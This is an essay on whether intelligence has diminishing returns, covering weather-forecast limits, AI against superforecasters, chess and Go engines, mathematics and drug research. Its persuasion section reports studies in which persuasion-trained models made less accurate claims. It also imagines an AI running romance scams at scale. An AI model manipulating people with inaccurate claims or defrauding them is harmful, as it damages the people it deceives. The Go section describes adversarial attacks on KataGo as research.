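### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather forecasting does follow something like the table, and scientists worked out its limit in advance. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there is a true limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast a particular day's weather, because errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide changes in about 63 per cent of the time. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest feature they can measure, they therefore gain only about 63 per cent as much extra warning as the time before. Like Walsh's halving gains,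 these add up to a finite total, about 2.7 times the first gain. Estimates of the limit have stayed close to two weeks, and Hindustan Times gives about 15 days.

For decades this limit hardly affected forecasters because they were so far short of it. The useful range of their forecasts grew by about a day per decade as satellites and computers improved. Scott Alexander mentions this progress on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in reply to a reader who thinks chaos will stop AI forecasters. Forecasts for six days ahead are much better than in 1990, and meteorologists can predict some broad features of the climate six months ahead, such as a strong El Niño. He accepts that a barrier exists somewhere but says nobody knows whether it is close to what people can do now or "light-years beyond it".

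In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that reducing errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days. This fits the arithmetic above if errors double about every day and a half.

Decades of expert work on weather forecasting evidently left room for improvement, and AI has since made some of that improvement. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model, trained on decades of past weather, alongside its physics-based one. The Centre reported that the AI model was up to 20 per cent better on some measures.

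In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, until its forecasts came as close as possible to what had happened. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to choose the starting conditions, so their result doesn't show that anyone can forecast a month ahead. When they put the same conditions into a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, so part of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that one such model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors that causes Lorenz's limit. So far, AI has improved forecasts only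 within that limit.

### How much room forecasters have

Elections and wars have no equivalent of Lorenz's theory, so researchers have to estimate the limit on predicting them from forecasters' results. In 2010 Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, with simple statistical models. The markets' typical errors were only about 3 per cent smaller for American football and 6 per cent smaller for films' box-office takings. Reeves thinks this may be because little else about such events is predictable.

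Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). He argues that sport is a poor guide because leagues try to keep it unpredictable. They cap salaries and share out new players to keep teams evenly matched, since people wouldn't watch if the tallest player always won. He also thinks the market's gain is larger than it looks. Adding the two teams' past results to a model that knew only which team was at home reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4. So whatever else the bettors knew improved the forecast half as much as knowing how good the two teams were.

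Goel and colleagues had anticipated the point about even matches. When they looked only at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, the best market's advantage was still small. Its typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the simple model.

Alexander's comparison with geopolitics is more persuasive. Always saying 50 per cent gives a Brier score, a measure of error, of 0.25. Professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus improve on this by about 0.13, which leaves an error of about 0.12. The markets in the football data improve on it by about 0.04, which leaves about 0.21. World events are therefore easier to predict than football, but these figures don't show how much of the remaining 0.12 anyone could remove.

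Alexander tries to guess. He uses a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35, the world's best team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then asks where AI would stop if its lead over the best people matched some other lead:

| Size of AI's final lead over the best people | AI's score | Chance it gives, on average, to an event that happens when the market says 50% | Brier score |
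|---|---|---|---|
| Markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| The best team's lead over earlier professionals | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Perfect chess's lead over the best human chess | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

The last column is a conversion that assumes the AI is well calibrated. The market's own score would be 0.25. For comparison, the injury report in the football example lowered the score to 0.15.

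These are loose guesses, as Alexander says, and there is no particular reason why forecasting should resemble chess. But they suggest that an AI could be far better than people by forecasters' standards and still be unsure about most things. Alexander would value even a small gain, because when he checks a market he usually already knows that the chance isn't 10 or 90 per cent and wants to know whether it is nearer 55 or 75. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond the best people, and a 30 per cent chance that it will plateau at or slightly above their level.

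### AI against the best forecasters

In October 2025, AI was still behind superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute test, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better).

By July 2026 the gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters had almost closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models. Its comparison with the superforecasters had a *p*-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, there would be a 41 per cent chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed. The *p*-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on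 questions from prediction markets, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

However, superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions, and it warns that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

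Metaculus compares people and AI on the same questions at the same time. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. It was then running a tournament in which ten of these "Pros" and the leading AI systems, or bots, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined each side's answers into a team forecast:

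| Tournament | Shared questions | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| January to April 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, bots would score about −20 if they gave 41 per cent to something that happened when the Pros had given it 50 per cent. They would score −1.25 if they gave it a little over 49 per cent.

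The Pros did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot. The best Pro averaged 25.3 points a question and the highest-placed bot 20.5, though their confidence intervals overlap. The bots had shown no clear trend over the four earlier tournaments, so most of their improvement came in a single step, and we can't project a steady rate from it.

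The Metaculus Cup is a more public contest, with about fifty questions each season. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551 in summer 2025. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

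A bot won the contest on 5 September. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, using a couple of thousand dollars' worth of data and computing power. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the match against the Pros. Its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and with fifty questions, luck can greatly affect the rankings. Preseen placed third in the spring but didn't reach the top five in the summer.

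Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting has therefore held so far. AI now forecasts roughly as well as trained people do. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", but it is premature to call the forecasting prediction falsified.

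AI reaching the human level isn't much evidence that people are near the limit either, because someone who expects AI to go far beyond us would also expect it to reach our level first. If people are near the limit, AI's progress should slow sharply from here. Alexander thinks we will have a good idea of whether this is happening within a year and a decisive answer within two.

The match with the Pros shows some headroom. If two forecasters had the same information and made the best possible use of it, they would give the same probability, and the Pros and bots evidently did not. Whenever two forecasts differ, the squared error of their average is lower than the average of their squared errors, by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7, the saving is 0.01. So when two forecasters are equally good overall but disagree, someone who averages their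 forecasts will beat both. A saving of that size would be small compared with the 0.12 that remains, but averaging is the crudest method and captures only part of the headroom.

Success at betting is a less reliable guide to the limit. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. He told Alexander that he couldn't multiply his money by as much again, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were now competing for the rest. His returns diminished because the market was small, whether or not his AI could have kept getting better at forecasting. We also hear more about people who made fortunes this way than about people who lost money.

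Nearly all of these questions are about what will happen, but someone choosing a policy needs to know what would happen if they chose it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the Institute thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

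### Persuasion

Irreducible error fits persuasion less well, because a persuader is limited mostly by how willing the listener is to change, while a forecaster is limited by chance and missing information. Barak and Edelman expect the persuader's limit to be strict, and doubt that superior intelligence helps much with manipulating people. They point out that it helps little in getting a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. An adult, unlike a dog, can follow an argument, so the comparison may understate how much intelligence helps.

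Early experiments with language models found diminishing returns. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models of different sizes write 720 messages about ten American political issues, then showed the messages to about 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. The best models already did this almost perfectly, so making them bigger could add little.

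That result covers only single messages and model size, and both restrictions turned out to matter. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which almost 77,000 people held conversations with 19 models. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. These methods worked largely by getting the models to make more factual claims, and where they increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate. Returns to model size had been falling, but other methods could still make models more persuasive.

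*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This is strong evidence against the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion in general, and it counts against Barak and Edelman's scepticism. But we can't tell from the ratio alone how easily people are persuaded. If canvassers persuaded 2 extra people in every 100 to give and the AI persuaded 6, the AI would be three times as effective, but 94 people would still be unmoved.

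Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is narrower, because it covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They had already criticised an earlier set of tests for not measuring this. Some of those tests asked participants only whether they believed a claim, so participants had nothing to lose. In another, participants could lose a £20 bonus by giving it to charity, but people often give to charity willingly. The same objection applies to the canvassing result, because a donor who is glad to have given hasn't acted against her interests in the sense they mean. Their prediction therefore remains untested.

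Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction may stay untested for some time, since researchers can't ethically try to talk people out of their savings. Some victims of romance scams lose everything they own, so people can certainly persuade others to act against their own interests. In such scams, patience and the number of people contacted may matter more than skill. Suppose a human fraudster succeeds in one conversation in a hundred and can hold twenty a day. An AI with the same success rate that held 100,000 conversations a day would find 5,000 times as many victims. The prediction would still be correct, because the AI would be no more persuasive than the fraudster in any one conversation.

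## How far machines have passed people in games and mathematics

Nobody knows what a perfect forecaster would score, so estimates of how much forecasting could improve are partly guesswork. Room for improvement is easier to measure in games because the rules are fixed, and in simple games we can work out perfect play exactly.

A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so even the most intelligent opponent could do no better than draw.

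Even in noughts and crosses, where perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, one perfect player can do better than another against a weak opponent. A first move in a corner leaves only one safe reply, the centre, while a first move in the centre leaves four, the corners. Against an opponent who replies at random, the corner opening therefore reaches a winning position seven times in eight, and the centre opening four times in eight.

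### How close chess engines are to perfect play

Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached. In the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan uses figures that put the engine Stockfish 17 a little above 3600. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his best could expect one or two points from a hundred games against it. A strong club player rated about 2160 is as far below Carlsen as Carlsen is below Stockfish. The gap is approximate because engines mostly play each other and their ratings are only loosely tied to people's.

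Regan also estimates how much further chess engines could improve. He thinks it plausible that Stockfish 17, with two hours a game and a little randomness in its moves, could score at least 25 per cent against any possible opponent. That score corresponds to a rating difference of just under 200 points, so perfect play would be rated no higher than the 3800s. If he is right, the best human player was rated about 900 points below perfect play, and engines have closed nearly four-fifths of that gap.

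The 25 per cent is an assumption, and Regan's estimate has risen. In 2016, in the online discussion *Estimated Elo Perfect Play* (yurikvelo and KWRegan), he put the ceiling below 3600. Another participant estimated 4400 to 4800 by extrapolating from the shrinking gains that engines get from extra time. By that estimate, engines have covered at most half the distance.

Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the limit on chess ratings at 4000, arguing that chess is a draw and that a strong enough player can always hold it. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't tell us where the ceiling is. Sixteen days later, Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, listed sixteen engines above 4000 at chess with shuffled starting positions. Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 on that list and 3829 on another that uses a different set of positions.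 A rating measures strength relative to a particular group of opponents, so "4000" means little unless we know which list it comes from.

### What more computing power adds

In older tests listed in Stockfish's *Useful data*, an engine given eight times the thinking time gained about 390 points in games that began with 10 seconds on the clock, or 130 per doubling. In one-minute games it gained 218 points, or 73 per doubling. Each doubling multiplied the odds by about 2.1 in the shorter games and 1.5 in the longer ones, so returns were diminishing even when measured in odds.

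Much of the decline comes from draws. When Stockfish running on eight processor threads played Stockfish running on one, the results were:

| Starting time | Wins for eight threads | Draws | Losses | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,606 | 540 | 15 | 327 |
| 60 seconds | 476 | 521 | 3 | 179 |

The share of draws rose from 25 to 52 per cent. In decisive games, the faster version was at least as dominant as before, although three losses are too few for a precise comparison.

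The choice of opening positions has a similar effect. When games start from roughly even positions, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 falls from 108 points in the shorter games to 72 in the longer ones. When they start from positions that favour one side, which makes a draw harder to reach, the lead stays at about 165. To keep up, the older version needs about six times as much thinking time in the shorter games and about 16 times as much in the longer ones. The newer engine is still much better, but its advantage changes the result less often when the starting position is even.

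Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, has gone furthest toward draws. In the final of the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, players drew 119 of 136 games, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and the others drew 116 of the 120 games they played among themselves. The champion won two games and drew 14. Before strong engines existed, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*.

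### Games in which the engine gives up a piece

A chess engine that mostly draws with other engines may still have a huge advantage over people. One way to measure that advantage is to remove one of the engine's pieces before it plays a person.

Volunteers have adapted the engine Leela Chess Zero for games in which it starts without a piece. In March 2024 an early version played without a knight against the grandmaster David Navara and lost, with two wins, two draws and six losses. The volunteers then trained a network specially for these games. In December the new version played without a knight against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, and beat him with six wins, seven draws and one loss, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

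Both matches were fast, and people do much better with more time. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8.5 to 0.5 with three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. Joel Benjamin, a much lower-rated grandmaster, had an hour plus 30 seconds a move and narrowly won. Both results appear in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), an online discussion. These and other results are in the table:

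| Leela plays without | Opponent's time | Opponent | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | Joel Benjamin | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Fabiano Caruana | 8 wins, 1 draw |
| A rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
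| A rook | 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A queen, with the opponent missing a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Lost 20 to 14 |
| A queen | 1 min | Online players rated above 3000 at that speed | 338 wins, 50 draws, 58 losses |

Lenderman's result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in a challenge with a $300 prize, and that he had a losing record on his first day. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost to Leela by 14 to 2 at knight odds and by 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

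The 90-minute rook games took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer, and nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97 per cent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates from these games that, with long thinking times, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it gives a rook and about 2600 if it gives a knight. The best players in the world are rated well above 2600, so they should win at knight odds if they have enough time. At rook odds, Leela's rating was about 600 points lower in the long games than in blitz.

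*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the method by comparing it to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each option a third of the time can't be exploited, but also doesn't take advantage of an opponent's habits. Against someone who plays rock half the time and splits the rest equally, always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Similarly, Leela often chooses moves that would be mistakes against a perfect opponent, because people tend to answer them badly.

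So a large advantage in skill can make up for a large disadvantage in material, at least against people who have little time to think. But we have no way to convert a missing rook into an equivalent disadvantage outside chess, such as a smaller army. Outside chess, people may also be able to take a week over a decision, consult colleagues or use their own machines.

### Go, and the meaning of "superhuman"

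In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. In January 2018, Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won. One game is weak evidence, but two stones is a large head start between professionals.

Programs this strong can also lose to tricks that would not fool an ordinary player. Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. It let KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounded the ring that KataGo had made. KataGo's estimate of its chances stayed high until it was too late to save the ring. An amateur on the research team learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's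 help.

KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, which helped but did not solve the problem. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. Another attacker, using a larger ring, won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version.

"Superhuman" can mean that a program beats everyone who plays it in the normal way, or that no person can beat it by any method. The Go program KataGo was superhuman only in the first sense. The distinction matters for systems with opponents, who will look for weaknesses and repeatedly exploit any they find.

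It also weakens Regan's estimate for chess. A program can beat every known opponent and still score under 3 per cent against one that nobody has built yet. Regan requires some randomness in Stockfish's moves partly for this reason. The long run of draws in correspondence chess is evidence for his estimate, but neither the randomness nor the draws rule out such an opponent.

People also have exploitable weaknesses. According to Blass, the international master Mario Villanueva played 177 games against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without one of its knights, and he lost 169 and won two. Plenty of practice against an opponent's tricks doesn't always teach someone to avoid them.

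### Mathematics

Progress on mathematics tests has been even faster. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that it then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. The scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43.

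People wrote the test's problems and knew the answers, so even a near-perfect score can't show mathematical ability beyond what specialists have between them. But no single mathematician could be expected to solve the whole set, so in that sense the result is already superhuman.

Unsolved problems are a better test of whether AI can do mathematics that people can't, but the results there are less clear. AI systems have solved only a few of the problems in FrontierMath's Erdős set. But OpenAI claims that an unreleased model has solved the far more famous Navier–Stokes problem. In October 2026 the company released 722 manuscripts by the same model, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

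Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. OpenAI warns that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, requires a wait of at least two years after publication and wants mathematicians to accept the proof. It therefore can't award the prize for OpenAI's solution before late 2028.

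If the main results hold up, people were far from the limit in mathematics. Mathematics also has no equivalent of the draw in chess to hide further improvement, since a mathematician who solves one problem can go on to another.

### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

In games and formal proofs, a computer can check success almost immediately, so an AI system can practise millions of times. Most work isn't like this. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI which improves itself inside a data centre will therefore not quickly become superintelligent in general. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He reasons as follows:

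1. Becoming skilled at a task nearly always takes practice.
2. AI companies don't have data that would let their models practise the majority of tasks.
3. Learning more from each piece of data won't help, because for most tasks the data don't exist.
4. Simulations won't help either. An AI can't judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand, and some information, such as what customers will choose, exists only once people have acted.
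5. So AI has to get the data by working throughout the economy, which takes time.

Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible. He expects progress to depend on a slow process of putting AI to work and learning from the results.

Some evidence supports him. He notes that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Leela's history also fits his first premise. The engine was already far better than people at ordinary chess when it lost to Navara at knight odds, and it improved greatly after special training.

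But skills do carry over between similar tasks. The version of Leela that gave up its queen for a knight used a network trained for playing without a rook, and still performed at about grandmaster level in blitz, with an estimated rating of 2582. These are two similar kinds of chess, so the result doesn't show that skill at mathematics carries over to running a company.

Reed's third premise is too strong. People often succeed at something they have never done by combining knowledge from other tasks, so data on the exact task need not be essential. The fourth is more convincing for markets than for engineering. The Apollo astronauts could practise Moon landings in simulators before anyone had landed there because engineers knew the relevant physics, but nobody has equally good equations for how voters or customers behave.

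Reed uses Twilight Imperium, a complicated board game that takes him about twelve hours, to illustrate the problem. He plans his strategy for weeks, but it falls apart within minutes of meeting other players. Yet somebody wins each game. An AI could likewise be wrong about much of what will happen and still do better than its rivals.

AI has also advanced outside games and mathematics. AI systems are now about level with professional forecasters and have beaten debate champions at persuasion. But AI can practise forecasting on past events, and researchers have tested persuasive AI on tens of thousands of people, so neither result shows that AI can do well at a task without practising it. Epoch found that models that rank highly in one subject tend to rank highly in others, but this doesn't show it either, because companies may have paid to train the models in each subject separately.

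METR's November 2026 results give Reed some support, since models that could handle programming tasks many hours long did badly at some tasks that need judgement. The gap could be temporary. Reed's case would be stronger if models kept improving at programming and mathematics for several more years without getting much better at tasks that need judgement, and weaker if they caught up without being trained on them.

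## Medicine and other work that waits on experiments

Finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks takes thousands of patients and several years, while a computer can check a formal proof in minutes. Medicine is therefore a good place to look for diminishing returns to intelligence. People in the dispute use it as an analogy, arguing that health has a natural upper limit and so perhaps intelligence does too. They also use it as evidence, because medical knowledge and spending have grown enormously while each dollar of research has produced fewer new drugs.

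### The analogy with health

Step by step, the analogy runs:

1. Health has a natural top. Better medicine brings people nearer to it, but nobody becomes a thousand times healthier than a healthy person.
2. Intelligence is like health.
3. So better technology may bring minds nearer to a top, but it won't produce one a thousand times more intelligent than an intelligent person.

The first step is true if health means having nothing wrong with you. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Vaccination wiped it out by 1980, so a better vaccine could not lower the number of cases now.

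But health has this upper limit because of what the word means. A motorcycle is much faster than a healthy runner, but it isn't healthier. Doctors mostly try to restore the body's normal function, while engineers building a machine to travel or to think have no reason to stop at what is normal for people. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so speed is a closer comparison than health.

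Lifespan is a harder case because it has no agreed maximum. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years in the twentieth century. He thinks AI could help double it again, to 150.

The first doubling came largely from preventing early deaths, which can raise life expectancy only so far. Suppose a third of children die in infancy and everyone else lives to 60. Life expectancy is then 40. Saving all the children raises it to 60, but after that it can rise only if adults live longer. Curing cancer would add only about three years in a rich country, by the usual estimates, because most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had risen more slowly since 1990.

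Amodei accepts that doubling life expectancy a second time would need different treatments, ones that slow ageing itself. He concludes that people are not at a theoretical limit, because some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent and some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles' long lives don't show that anyone can make a human body last as long. Still, the recent slowdown in life expectancy gains may mean only that one way of lengthening life is nearly used up.

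### Fewer new drugs for the money

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is roughly a hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, to contrast it with Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips over the same decades.

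By 2010, developing a new drug took an average of $2.17 billion in research spending, including spending on failures, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. The post jokingly extends the trend to 2329, when developing one drug would cost more than the whole world produces.

In a later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell writes that the decline ended around 2010 and a modest upturn followed. US regulators had been approving 20 to 30 drugs a year, and the number has roughly doubled since. However, each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. The upturn is also small compared with the earlier fall.

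Drug approvals are a crude measure, because a vaccine that lets billions of people return to normal life counts the same as a cancer treatment that adds a few weeks. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used years of life saved instead. In the mid-1980s, each published trial of a cancer treatment was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 Americans, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. They also estimated that research effort across the US economy has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

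Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* presents the decline in drug research as evidence of diminishing returns in science generally. But these figures measure returns on money or trials, not intelligence, so what they imply about intelligence depends on why the returns fell.

The number of drugs per dollar fell between 1950 and 2010, even though DNA sequencing, chemical screening and computer modelling all spread widely or became far cheaper. A shortage of computing and laboratory technology is therefore an unlikely cause of the decline.

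Past success explains part of the decline. Scannell and his colleagues called this the "better than the Beatles" problem. It would be hard to sell new pop songs if each had to be better than the Beatles, the Beatles' records were free, and nobody ever tired of them. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to about a tenth, but the drug works as well as before. In 1994 about a third of US prescriptions were for generics, and now over 90 per cent are. Companies therefore look for new drugs for conditions where the old ones don't work, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease, and these tend to be the hardest to treat.

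Regulation and ethics also affect how quickly medicine advances. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors treated many patients as experimental material. This may have been very productive, but it would horrify people today. Regulators also expect better evidence for a new drug when good drugs already exist.

The other cause that Scannell stresses is the quality of the tests that researchers use to choose drugs before trying them on patients. Tests on infected animals were good at finding antibiotics, and companies launched nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970. Those drugs are now cheap, so companies have little reason to use these tests to find more. The diseases that remain are often those with poor tests. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, and companies had chosen them using laboratory and animal tests that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate.

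The effect of a poor test can be large. Suppose the quality of candidate drugs follows a bell curve, and researchers take forward whichever candidate does best in a laboratory test:

| Candidates tested | Correlation between the test and results in patients | Average quality of the chosen drug, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

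Doubling the correlation between test results and outcomes in patients helps more than testing a hundred times as many candidates. Drug research could therefore become less productive even as screening became vastly cheaper, if the tests got worse at predicting those outcomes.

This makes the decline poor evidence that greater intelligence would add little. Inventing a test that predicts what a drug will do in patients is a difficult intellectual problem. Scannell thinks companies invest too little in such tests because rivals can use the results without paying for the tests.

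### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly argues that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments. On The Technium, he uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything ever published, he writes, because the necessary data don't exist yet and have to come from experiments. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, since nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

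Kelly doesn't think simulations avoid the problem. A simulation can run faster than the thing it imitates only by leaving something out, and researchers still have to check it against the real thing at the real thing's pace. This is true, but a simulation can sometimes leave out nearly everything and still be accurate. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead using models that ignore almost everything about the Moon except its size, mass and motion. Nobody knows whether models of cells can be simplified that much and stay accurate.

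Kelly accepts that simulations help researchers pick the most promising paths and that AI will speed up discovery significantly. He objects to the idea of instant progress, so his argument is compatible with progress that is very fast by today's standards.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to an earlier version of Kelly's argument, lists four ways to speed up experiments: run them faster, make them more efficient, run them in parallel, and choose better ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. It gives no evidence for those numbers, but a standard puzzle shows that such a reduction is possible.

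If one of 1,000 blood samples is infected and a test takes a week, testing the samples one after another could take 19 years. A lab could instead number the samples in binary, which requires ten digits, and mix ten pools. The first pool would contain a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The pools that test positive show which digits of the infected sample's number are 1. This identifies the sample with ten tests instead of up to a thousand, and all ten can run in the same week.

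Nine tests wouldn't always be enough, however clever the experimenter is, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 samples. No one could get the answer in less than a week, either. Biology is rarely this simple, since results are noisy and researchers often don't know all the possible answers in advance. But experiments still have to supply a certain amount of information, and each still takes a certain amount of time.

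*Think Twice* also gives examples of inventions that came long after people had what they needed to make them. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes came more than two thousand years later. The ancient Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, yet the first famous flight was in 1783. These examples suggest that a lack of good ideas sometimes delays inventions, although such cases are easy to pick with hindsight.

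Another example is weaker. *Think Twice* says that radar and jet aircraft were invented in the six years of the Second World War, but Britain had working radar stations before the war, and the first jet flew a few days before it began.

### Reasoning and new facts

In 2026 Clifford Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion, made a more general version of Kelly's argument. He writes that people hold "a thin scatter of facts about the world" and that reasoning fills the space between them. In programming, mathematics and most administrative work, that space is fairly smooth and answers are easy to check, so a better reasoner can be "close to godlike". But Sosin argues that most of what matters depends on complex systems, where this is less true, and that people need contact with reality there because better reasoning doesn't produce new facts.

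This is nearly true by definition if "facts" means observations. How much it limits AI depends on what people could still work out from the observations they already have.

Sometimes researchers can learn a good deal from existing papers before running a new experiment. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers go white and numb in the cold. Nobody had connected the two findings. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three years later gave his idea some support.

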